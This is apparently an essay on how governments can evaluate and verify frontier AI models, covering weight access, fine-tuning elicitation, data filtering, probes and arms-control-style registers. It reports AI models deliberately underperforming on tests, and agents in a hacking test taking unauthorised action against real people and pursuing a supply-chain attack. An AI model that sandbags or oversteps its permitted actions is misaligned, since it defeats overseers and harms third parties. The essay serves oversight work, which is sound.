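*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model on the Zero Energy cyber range from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November. Four days were enough because AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and because the model succeeded every time. If the model had failed every time, AISI would have had little chance to find out why in four days.

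Outside testers often get much less time than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues found that the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the outside evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's account of its first year gives an idea of what testers can do in that time. It described three tiers of testing, in which worrying results in one tier led to testing in the next.

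| Tier | Main work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation designed for this model, new attack strategies, some work by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full testing by experts, and possibly studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

Testers with less than a week would barely finish the first tier, and AISI said this tier gives low confidence that the tests have brought out the model's best performance. Completing all three tiers in order would take a month or more, so even the Code's 20 business days might not be enough for a model that did alarmingly well in the first tier. These estimates date from 2024. Testers may have become faster since then, but the tasks have also become longer.

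A higher rate limit can partly make up for a lack of time. Suppose that testers want 300 attempts on a range like Zero Energy, enough to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1% if every attempt fails. At 15.4 hours each, the attempts would take more than six months one after another, or about ten days with 20 running at a time. Zorz gives a median of 73.1 million tokens per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, so 20 simultaneous runs would need a rate limit of about 1.6 million tokens per minute. At $168 per attempt, the testing would cost about $50,000, a small sum for a government, which may find the rate limit harder to get.

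Running attempts in parallel helps much less with elicitation, because testers have to see how one round went before they can improve the next. If each run takes 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, five days allow two complete rounds and 20 business days (four weeks) allow up to 15, although reading the transcripts would reduce that number. In later rounds, testers can fix a tool that keeps crashing or retry a strategy that nearly worked. Without those rounds, a null result may be due mostly to the testers' first choice of prompt rather than a lack of capability.

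A government can save some of this time by writing the tasks, practising on public models and agreeing on the conditions before it gets access. For instance, running an older model through Zero Energy and checking which machines it could reach might have exposed the router fault before the important runs began.

It should also ask to keep its access after the developer releases the model, including to the checkpoint it first tested. Testing after release can correct an earlier result, as AISI's May results for Mythos Preview did, though it can't prevent the release. With both checkpoints, testers could also run another 40 attempts on each to find out whether the later one is better.

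## Testing with access to the weights

AISI called its Zero Energy results a floor because better software or a larger budget might have raised them. Testers with access to a model's weights can also try to raise a score by retraining the model, and they can examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Both methods are most useful after a model fails a test, when an official wants to know whether the model lacks the ability or something is stopping it from using it.

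Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for this kind of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that testers who see only inputs and outputs rely heavily on guessing what to ask. Testers with access to the weights can also search mathematically for dangerous inputs, study what the model has learned, and fine-tune it to show abilities it normally doesn't. The evidence for fine-tuning has become much stronger since 2024, while the evidence for reading a model's internal activity has improved less.

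### What each step adds

| Step beyond an ordinary API | What the tester gains | Claims it strengthens most |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | The chance of an answer, without sampling it many times | Success rate and comparison |
| Fine-tuning on chosen data | A way to bring out abilities that prompts don't reach | Ceiling |
| Internal activations | Signs of knowledge that the answers don't show | Ceiling, though weakly |
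| A copy of the weights | The same model next year, on the tester's own machines | Comparison, and any result that someone wants to recheck |

Output probabilities let testers measure a score with fewer questions. Suppose a test has 200 multiple-choice questions, and the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of them and a 30% chance on the other half, so its true score is 60%. If testers ask each question once, the score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 3.5 percentage points. If they read the probability of the right answer directly, only the choice of questions adds chance error, and the standard error falls to about 2.1 points. They would need about 530 questions to get the same precision by asking each question once.

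This works less well for a model that reasons at length, because the probability of its answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write. It hardly works at all for an agent attacking a network, where thousands of command sequences might succeed and nobody can add up all their probabilities.

Testers who have a copy of the weights don't need to negotiate several conditions that API testers do, because the developer can't swap the checkpoint, end the test period or see the questions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this stability among the benefits of *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. Testers who later think of a better prompt can try it on the same model and find out how much they missed the first time.

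### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared methods that search for better prompts with methods that change a model's weights or internal activity. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used eight published methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved several versions during this process, which gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five methods of the first kind and six of the second, and measured the result with a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing scores about 25%.

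The table gives scores for the original model and for the best version from some of the suppression methods.

| Model | Before any attempt at recovery | Best prompting method | Best method that changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
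| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Average of all eight suppression methods | 28% | 32% | 61% |

A government with only API access to the Representation Rerouting version would have measured a score of 28% at best and might have concluded that the model knew almost no dangerous biology. If knowledge counts as recovered when the model regains at least half of its lost score, the best prompting methods recovered it in none of the eight versions, while methods that change the model recovered it in seven. The exception, Tamper Attack Resistance, had also lost much of its ability to write fluent text, so its resistance is less impressive than it looks.

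The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. AISI staff then tried prompting methods that most of the team had never seen, and the number fell to 60. The second test was fairer, and fine-tuning still did well.

On the original model, however, the best prompt beat every method that changed the model. Fine-tuning helps most when somebody has suppressed an ability, and a tester who replaced prompting with fine-tuning would sometimes get a lower score. The experiment used one small model and a multiple-choice test, so the size of the effect on a frontier model that attacks networks is unknown.

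Fine-tuning can also help with testing models that customers will never be able to retrain, because the results can help predict what a future prompt might bring out. Adding results from the tampering methods modestly improved Che and colleagues' predictions of how well the best prompt would do, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

A model might also underperform on purpose. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an exercise that tested ten ways of detecting this. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse under certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably identify those models. Further training brought out the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the ordinary ones too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model had underperformed on purpose. An official who only wants to know what the model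 can do may not need to know whether its earlier score was deliberately low.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with open weights, so anyone could retrain them. Before the release, the company tried to act as a well-funded attacker would. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

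Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This result is much better evidence of a limit on the model's capabilities than a failed prompt, because the researchers tried to disprove the claim. However, they worked for a company that wanted to release the model, and they could try only the methods and data they had in 2025. Because the weights are public, a government that doubts the result can have its own specialists repeat the test without asking OpenAI.

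### When the developer filters the training data

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning something dangerous by removing it from the training data. An official can't determine how durable this safeguard is through ordinary prompting, since a model trained on filtered data may look weak until someone trains it on what was removed.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave grounds for optimism. It describes language models trained on data filtered to remove text on certain biology topics. These models did as well as others on general tests and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. AISI, which took part in the research, said filtering could be more than ten times as effective against this kind of retraining as defences added after training.

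AISI staff and outside researchers then tested the same safeguard on biological models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used a family of models that learn from protein sequences roughly as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned Evo 2, a biological model trained on filtered data, and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But they had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost performance they had recovered.

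Filtering worked, though unevenly. On 31 sets of laboratory measurements of viral proteins, the average correlation between the largest model's predictions about mutations and the real results fell by 0.124. On 186 sets for other proteins, it hardly changed. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342. This was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. A developer could truthfully say that it had removed every viral protein from the training data, but an official who inferred that the model was worse at predicting influenza mutations would probably be wrong.

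Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took computing time worth $47 to $79. Recovering the mutation predictions took computing time worth roughly $16 to $24. AISI, which announced the study on 26 October, described the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

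This result seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance* mostly because the two use different units. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step run from *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. Filtering can therefore be far more durable than other safeguards and still be cheap to undo. In the protein study, the cost rose with model size, so filtered capabilities might be harder to restore in larger models.

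The dollar figures cover only computing. They leave out the skill needed for the training and the effort of collecting the data, which might be the harder part for an attacker. The study also did not measure whether anyone could use the restored model to make a dangerous virus. An official who hears that a developer has filtered its data could ask how much it would cost to restore the ability, and whether that figure includes skilled labor and data collection as well as computing.

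### Reading the model's internal activity

Testers can sometimes detect knowledge without retraining the model. A *probe* is a simple statistical model that testers train to predict something from another model's activations. For example, they might show a model 1,000 questions, half of them about dangerous viruses, and check whether a probe can predict from the activations which questions are about those viruses. If it can, the model represents the difference internally, even if its answers don't show it.

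Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that simple probes could pick up dual-use signals in biological models whose developers had filtered the training data. This is evidence against a claim that filtering removed the knowledge entirely. It is weaker evidence that anyone could use the knowledge, because a probe can detect information that the model itself never uses.

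A probe that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues use the example of an auditor who worries that a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. If a probe can't predict from the activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is better evidence against this behavior than a set of answers that show no sign of it. But the activations might still encode the user's politics in a form that this probe can't detect.

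In 2024 Casper and colleagues hoped that a thorough understanding of a model's computations would eventually provide evidence that a failure doesn't exist, which queries can't provide. They also said that nobody knew how to reach that understanding for large models. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic acknowledged in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for reading internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

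Anthropic has full access to its own models and one of the best-known interpretability teams, so an outside government shouldn't expect to do better in a few weeks. It can still use probes to choose what to test further. If activations suggest that a model can detect a test or has knowledge that its answers don't show, testers can fine-tune it on that subject. If the probes find nothing suspicious, that should change an official's view of the model very little.

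### Models that any government can download

Governments can already get the weights of some of the world's most capable models, because several Chinese companies publish theirs. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the US testing centre, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's API. To check its setup, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

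CAISI could then test the company's other claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On an unpublished CAISI test that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly worse on the unpublished test than even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to stay ahead, but other governments can run the same weights on their own tests.

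AISI found a similar gap in hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier than GLM-5.2. In 2025 the best open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. A government that can't access a closed model can therefore learn something about it by waiting for a comparable open-weight model, although by then everyone else will have the capability too.

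Neither agency reported retraining GLM-5.2. CAISI tested no version without the refusal training, and AISI did no special elicitation, which it said probably made its scores slightly too low. Although both had the weights, they in effect ran very good API tests. CAISI checked ten exploit-writing tasks for refusals and found none, so refusals probably didn't distort its hacking scores. But the scores are still estimates of what the model does when prompted, and a determined attacker who downloads the weights has other options, such as retraining it.

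The wording of the prompt also affected the results. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. CAISI needed the company's advice for this, but not its cooperation, because Z.ai had published the prompt.

A government can learn a good deal about a model before its weights are released, as it did with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Because of how the model was hosted, the agencies could run only a selection of tests. K3 took over The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which is enough to show that it can. It did not gain full control of the target program with any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, whereas the most capable models did so with 20 on average. Once the weights were public,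 a government could have fine-tuned K3 on similar flaws to test whether it would still fail on all 41.

Moonshot soon showed that K3 had room to improve. In the autumn it announced K3.1 Pro, which it described as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 56% to 61%. Any estimate of K3's ceiling in July would have applied to only one set of weights, and people who download those weights can also train them further.

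Open weights also let officials check claims by a model's competitors. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers wrote for Anthropic, which sells competing models and contrasted GLM-5.3 with them. A government that suspects bias can download GLM-5.3 and run its own test, which it couldn't do for a claim about Mythos 5.1.

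Results from safeguard tests mean less for an open-weight model, because people who run it themselves can remove its refusals. An opinion article in Just Security cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Even if the model had refused them all, it would have been only a little safer. CAISI says its results for GLM-5.2 set only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

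Downloading a model is free, but running it may not be cheap. K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters. If they were compressed to one byte each, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, the weights would take up about three terabytes, and a government would need at least 22 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold them. Retraining all the weights would take several times as much memory. The $79 in the protein study paid for computing time on a model about a thousandth the size of K3.1 Pro.

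### What the weights don't show

The model is only one part of the product a company's customers use. Filters and account monitoring are separate programs on the developer's servers, so testers with the weights of a closed model would still need access to the filters to judge how well they work. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results from CAISI's, especially for safeguards. The weights also contain no record of who uses the model or for what, and once a company has published them, even the company can't find out.

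Fine-tuning can miss an ability, just as prompting can. Casper and colleagues point out that it usually requires precise settings, which developers may have found only after weeks or months of testing. An outsider who guesses these settings badly could damage the model and mistake the damage for a lack of ability. Testers can reduce this risk by trying their method on a model with a known hidden ability. Che and colleagues have published 64 such models. If a method recovers the hidden knowledge in 56 of them, testers can estimate that it misses about one time in eight, at least for this kind of suppression. This is a rough false negative rate, which test reports usually leave out.

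Fine-tuning can also make a model look more dangerous than it was. If testers train a model on thousands of worked attacks, a high score may reflect what they taught it. Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples in each of their short fine-tuning runs, which is too few to teach a model much biology, so the training must mostly have recovered what it already knew. A score that reflects new teaching is still useful for an open-weight model, since an attacker could do the same training, but it overstates the present danger of a closed model that customers can't retrain. It would become relevant to the closed model if someone stole the weights. Testers should therefore report the scores before and after training, and how much training they did.

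### Access without handing over a copy

Developers of closed models won't send their weights to a foreign ministry. Outsiders can work on a model in three main ways while the weights stay under the developer's control.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended API | Testers send training data or code to the developer's servers and get back results | Testers can work from another country | Detailed outputs may help someone reconstruct parts of the model |
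| Supervised work on site | Testers use the model directly in a secure room at the company | Testers can change their methods as they go | Travel, supervision, and possibly a licence for foreign staff |
| Secure enclave | The developer loads the model and the government loads its tests into a protected part of a computer that neither can look inside | The test questions stay private as well as the weights | Slow and awkward for large models |

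The extended API has the best record. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 since 2023 without giving them its weights. Che and colleagues recount that outside researchers used this service and found that training on as few as ten examples could get past the model's safeguards, an important weakness that OpenAI might not have wanted to publicize. But a commercial fine-tuning service doesn't show activations, and the developer may filter the training data.

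The best precedents for on-site testing come from other fields. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. An AI company could give visiting testers temporary accounts, log everything they do and keep their devices off its network. Foreign officials might also need permission from the company's government. The American order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals even from ordinary use of two Anthropic models, so they almost certainly could not have examined the weights.

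Secure enclaves are the least mature of the three. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, tried the idea with Anthropic and AISI in 2024, using a small public model instead of a frontier one. The trial showed that the parties could cooperate this way, but not that the method would work for a model hundreds or thousands of times larger. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that enclaves still required everyone to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably had to handle large computations more efficiently before developers could rely on them at scale.

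Developers have real reasons to hesitate to give testers this access. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from output probabilities alone, and activations and gradients could reveal more. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They note that sharing a small part of the weights might be harmless, but some combinations of weights and activations could let a tester reconstruct far more than the company meant to share. They suggest letting a company object to a particular request and having someone else decide, which seems better than refusing all requests or granting them all.

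Companies also worry that testers who visit several developers will carry secrets between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. This argument is reasonable for private auditors, who can sign the same confidentiality agreements as employees, but it is less convincing for a foreign government, which would be much harder to sue.

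The objection about misuse became stronger in 2026. AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking test, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a *supply-chain attack*, an attack on software that other people rely on. If one of the most experienced government testers can lose control of a test, a developer may reasonably refuse to let a newer agency use its own network to run a model retrained to never refuse requests. AISI has since tightened its security, but says that work remains. The incident is a reason to run such tests on isolated machines, which all three arrangements allow.

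The last objection is that supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person at the company and standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate each test separately. Casper and colleagues describe another way to save time, in which testers get full access to a mock version of the model, write their tests on it, and send the finished code to the company to run on the real one.

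A government could start preparing now by using an open-weight model as the mock version. It could develop its fine-tuning code on GLM-5.2, then ask a developer to run the code on a closed model. To check that the training took place, it could add a few harmless invented facts to the training data, such as the name of a town that doesn't exist, and ask the model about them afterwards.

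## Checking which models exist and which one was tested: arms control

Even a government with full access to a model's weights can't tell from the weights whether the company's customers use the same model, or whether the company has a stronger one. More testing of the model won't answer either question, because the evidence is elsewhere in the company.

The second question became more pressing in November 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove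 the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematics problems. A company can publish results like these without disclosing how many such models it has or how well they can break into networks.

Unreleased models can also do harm. According to Mills, they were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An outside government therefore has reason to ask about them even if nobody plans to sell them in its country.

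Governments have asked similar questions about each other's nuclear weapons for decades. They want to know whether a list of missiles is accurate and complete.

### How New START worked

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Satellites can count missile silos, but one missile can carry several warheads under its nose cone. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the information that the two countries shared:

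- *Data exchanges.* Twice a year, each country declared its totals and how many weapons it had at each base.
- *Notifications.* Between exchanges, each reported changes, such as a missile moving into storage. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its Votkinsk factory, which helped American satellites to follow it.
- *Unique identifiers.* Every missile and heavy bomber had its own number, which inspectors could compare with the database.
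- *Inspections.* Each country could make 18 short-notice visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites that held only non-deployed ones.

By 1 February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, or nearly six a day, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), when inspectors visited a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

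The hosts had to declare a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose. They couldn't correct a false number afterwards, and the State Department thought the risk of getting caught helped deter false declarations.

### What a sample can miss

Suppose that a list has 100 entries, five of them false, and inspectors check ten at random. The chance that they miss all five is:

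(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 58%

Inspectors who check ten entries therefore have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five false ones. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 45 entries. If they instead return each year to check a new sample of ten, and the same five entries stay false, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one within three years.

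The length of a list hardly affects the chance that random checks will find a false entry. Russia's last declaration under the New START treaty, in September 2022, covered 540 deployed missiles and bombers. If 27 of those entries (5%) had been false, ten random checks would have had about a 40% chance of finding at least one, despite covering less than 2% of the list. The same arithmetic applies to a list of AI models or test results.

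If a country lists 100 missiles but has 101, inspectors who choose from the list will never find the extra one, even if they check every entry. Identifiers help because if anyone sees a missile whose number isn't in the database, its absence is already a violation, and the other country doesn't need to work out where the missile came from. An AI register could work the same way. If a leaked document mentioned a model that the company hadn't registered, officials could ask about that specific omission.

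### What the United States could no longer check

The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

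The State Department's findings for 2024 give an idea of what a government can learn without inspections. The department had high confidence that Russia hadn't gone far above the limits. But Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum, and the department couldn't determine whether it had stayed under the limit. It thought Russia might at times have exceeded it by a small number. Inspections wouldn't have removed all the uncertainty, but the department called them, together with the data and notifications, "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance.

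An outside government would probably have a similar problem with an AI company. It might notice a large new data centre, but not a few extra weeks of training on an existing model. The closer a model's declared ability is to a threshold, the more a small error or omission matters.

### Correct and complete declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully. Its inspectors call a country's declaration *correct* if what it lists is accurate, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Rockwood, who worked at the agency for 28 years, recounts in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that it at first focused mainly on declared material at declared facilities. It evaluated each facility separately and didn't look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

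In 1991, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that accurate accounts of the country's declared material could not have revealed. After the Gulf War, a UN ceasefire resolution had given them far more authority than inspectors normally have. One inspector later called these "dream conditions for verification" in an interview for a training course by PNNL, an American national laboratory. Iraqi officials still denied a team access to sites that June. Photographs in the IAEA Bulletin (1992) show what inspectors eventually found, huge magnet poles for the programme's uranium enrichment machines.

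The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, and in May 1997 its board approved the *Additional Protocol*, which countries can add to their existing agreements with the agency. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform programme, describes the new powers in an article for the agency (2003). Countries that accept the protocol give inspectors information about everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site. They also report on nuclear research and exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can collect environmental samples away from declared sites to look for traces of undeclared work.

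The inspectors then look for inconsistencies, such as a country importing more specialised equipment than its declared programme needs, or producing more material than it can account for. The agency also uses satellite images, trade journals and information from other governments, and asks the country to explain any inconsistencies. Hooper stresses that this depends on cooperation. South Africa helped inspectors a great deal to check its first declaration, and the process eventually succeeded. North Korea cooperated at the start, but less and less as problems appeared. When Hooper wrote, the agency still couldn't conclude whether North Korea's first declaration was complete.

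Rockwood agrees with critics that nobody can prove a country has no secret programme, but says inspectors can look for signs of one and gain confidence if a serious search finds none. In 2003 the IAEA correctly concluded, with high confidence, that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear weapons programme.

The IAEA often can't confirm that a country has declared all its nuclear material, even though its inspectors are trained and have legal powers. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for another 61 (45%) it could draw that conclusion only about declared material. An AI agency that has spent two weeks testing one model through an API therefore shouldn't claim that a company has disclosed all its models.

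### Measuring each other's explosions

Checking a single declared item can also be hard if the measurement isn't calibrated. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to check each other with seismic stations, which record the waves an explosion sends through the earth. American scientists estimated the size of an explosion from the strength of its waves, using a formula based on tests in Nevada and the Sahara.

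Hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves, so the formula gave estimates that were too high for places where the waves travel more easily. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, it gave an estimate of 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). The formula also overestimated explosions at Soviet test sites, and disagreement over how large to make the correction fed American suspicions that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty.

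In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help resolve the dispute (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). They planned one nuclear test in each country, with scientists from both sides measuring each explosion on site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988), and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The American team used CORRTEX, which measures how quickly the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb.

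Seismologists could check their remote methods against the on-site results. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom estimated from seismic waves that the Soviet explosion was 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They gave an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at the 68% level, or a range of about 88 to 145 kilotons. At the 95% level, the range would be roughly 70 to 180, which includes sizes above the 150-kiloton limit. A single remote estimate would therefore have been weak evidence of whether a test near that limit was legal. The treaty's provisions also allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, because weapon designers couldn't predict the exact size of an explosion.

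Van der Vink and Paine argue that American opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. They say the main obstacle was that several US administrations didn't want further limits. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, so he wasn't a neutral observer. But officials should be just as wary if a company uses the imperfections of outside testing as a reason to allow none.

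A government and an AI company could run their own joint experiment. Two teams would test the same model, one through an API and the other on site with permission to retrain it. If the on-site team got the model to complete twice as many tasks, the government would know roughly how much its API tests had missed. It could then interpret API results for other models more cautiously.

The Alaskan test shows the risk of applying that correction everywhere. In Che and colleagues' experiment, changing the model usually recovered far more suppressed knowledge than prompting did, but prompting worked slightly better on the original model. A correction based on the versions with suppressed knowledge would have been badly wrong for the original, so a joint experiment should include models with different kinds of safety training.

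### Devices for AI

These devices address the questions of which model is in use and whether others exist.

| Device | Question it helps with | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of models with fingerprints | Which model is this? | Fingerprints work now; a full register of internal models is a proposal |
| Statistical comparison of answers | Is the API still serving the same model? | Usable now by anyone with API access and saved answers |
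| Hardware attestation | Which model is this chip running? | Chips offer the basic function; covering a company's whole service is a proposal |
| Records of computing use | Has the company trained something else? | Companies keep records; full outside checks are a proposal |
| Staff interviews | What do employees use? | Possible now if the company agrees |
| Whistleblowers | What did the company leave out? | Possible now, but nobody can schedule them |

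### A register of models

A register of models needs a rule for what counts as a model. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. The rule was arbitrary, but inspectors could apply it by counting bombers. The claim "no stronger model exists" has no such rule. A company could make it truthfully even if it had a new model that was better at hacking but worse at poetry, or one that hadn't quite finished training.

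A government might instead ask for every checkpoint that took more than a stated amount of computing to train, or that anyone outside the training team can use. This would include some harmless models, but it would leave less room for argument. An entry might read like this (the details are invented):

> Checkpoint 3.2-b, trained further from 3.2-a, finished on 4 November 2026. Its weights match the fingerprint filed that day. About 600 employees have used it since 9 November, and no customers have access. The checkpoint took over the agreed test network in 14 of 20 attempts.

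The *fingerprint* would be a hash of the weights, so a government that downloads an open-weight model can check in minutes that it has the published version. For a closed model, inspectors could watch the company's engineers compute the hash on a server that customers use. They wouldn't need a copy of the weights, just as New START inspectors didn't need to look under the warheads' covers.

Requiring an exact hash match is sometimes too strict. A company may compress the weights to run them more cheaply, or only rearrange the file, and either would change the hash. The register would have to list each compressed version and the checkpoint it came from. Otherwise inspectors would soon get used to hashes that don't match.

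The EU already has part of a register. Article 52 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing a computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. The article doesn't require a fingerprint for each checkpoint, and a company may dispute whether it covers a model that nobody outside the company can use.

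### Comparing answers through an API

Officials can compare models without seeing their weights. While they have access to the declared model, they save many of its answers to a fixed set of prompts. Later they send the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts and check the new answers against the saved ones.

For example, suppose the declared model answers "heads" 50% of the time when a tester asks it to name one side of a coin, and a replacement does so 60% of the time. With about 390 answers from each model, testers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They can't know beforehand which prompt will distinguish two models, so they should use many and adjust the calculation for the number of comparisons.

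A difference between the testers' saved answers and the public model's answers doesn't prove that the company changed the weights. It may have changed the system prompt or a filter, or moved the model to different chips, where small rounding differences can affect the answers. Testers also need to save answers from the public configuration. If all their saved answers come from a helpful-only version with the filters off, the two sets will differ even if the company has been honest.

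If the answers match, the officials have fairly good evidence that the company hasn't replaced the model with a very different one. They have weaker evidence against a small change, such as extra training on one kind of attack, because it might hardly affect the model's other answers. The company could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the declared model, so testers should mix the prompts with ordinary requests.

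Comparing a model's answers with ones saved from an earlier test is still useful because it costs little to run and doesn't require the company to agree to a visit. If testers had saved answers from the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, they could have checked whether a later checkpoint under the same name behaved differently.

### Asking the chip

*Hardware attestation* uses a chip to report what it is running:

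1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a way to check signatures made with it.
2. When the chip starts a protected session, the system computes hashes of the software it has loaded. With suitable software, it can include a hash of the weights.
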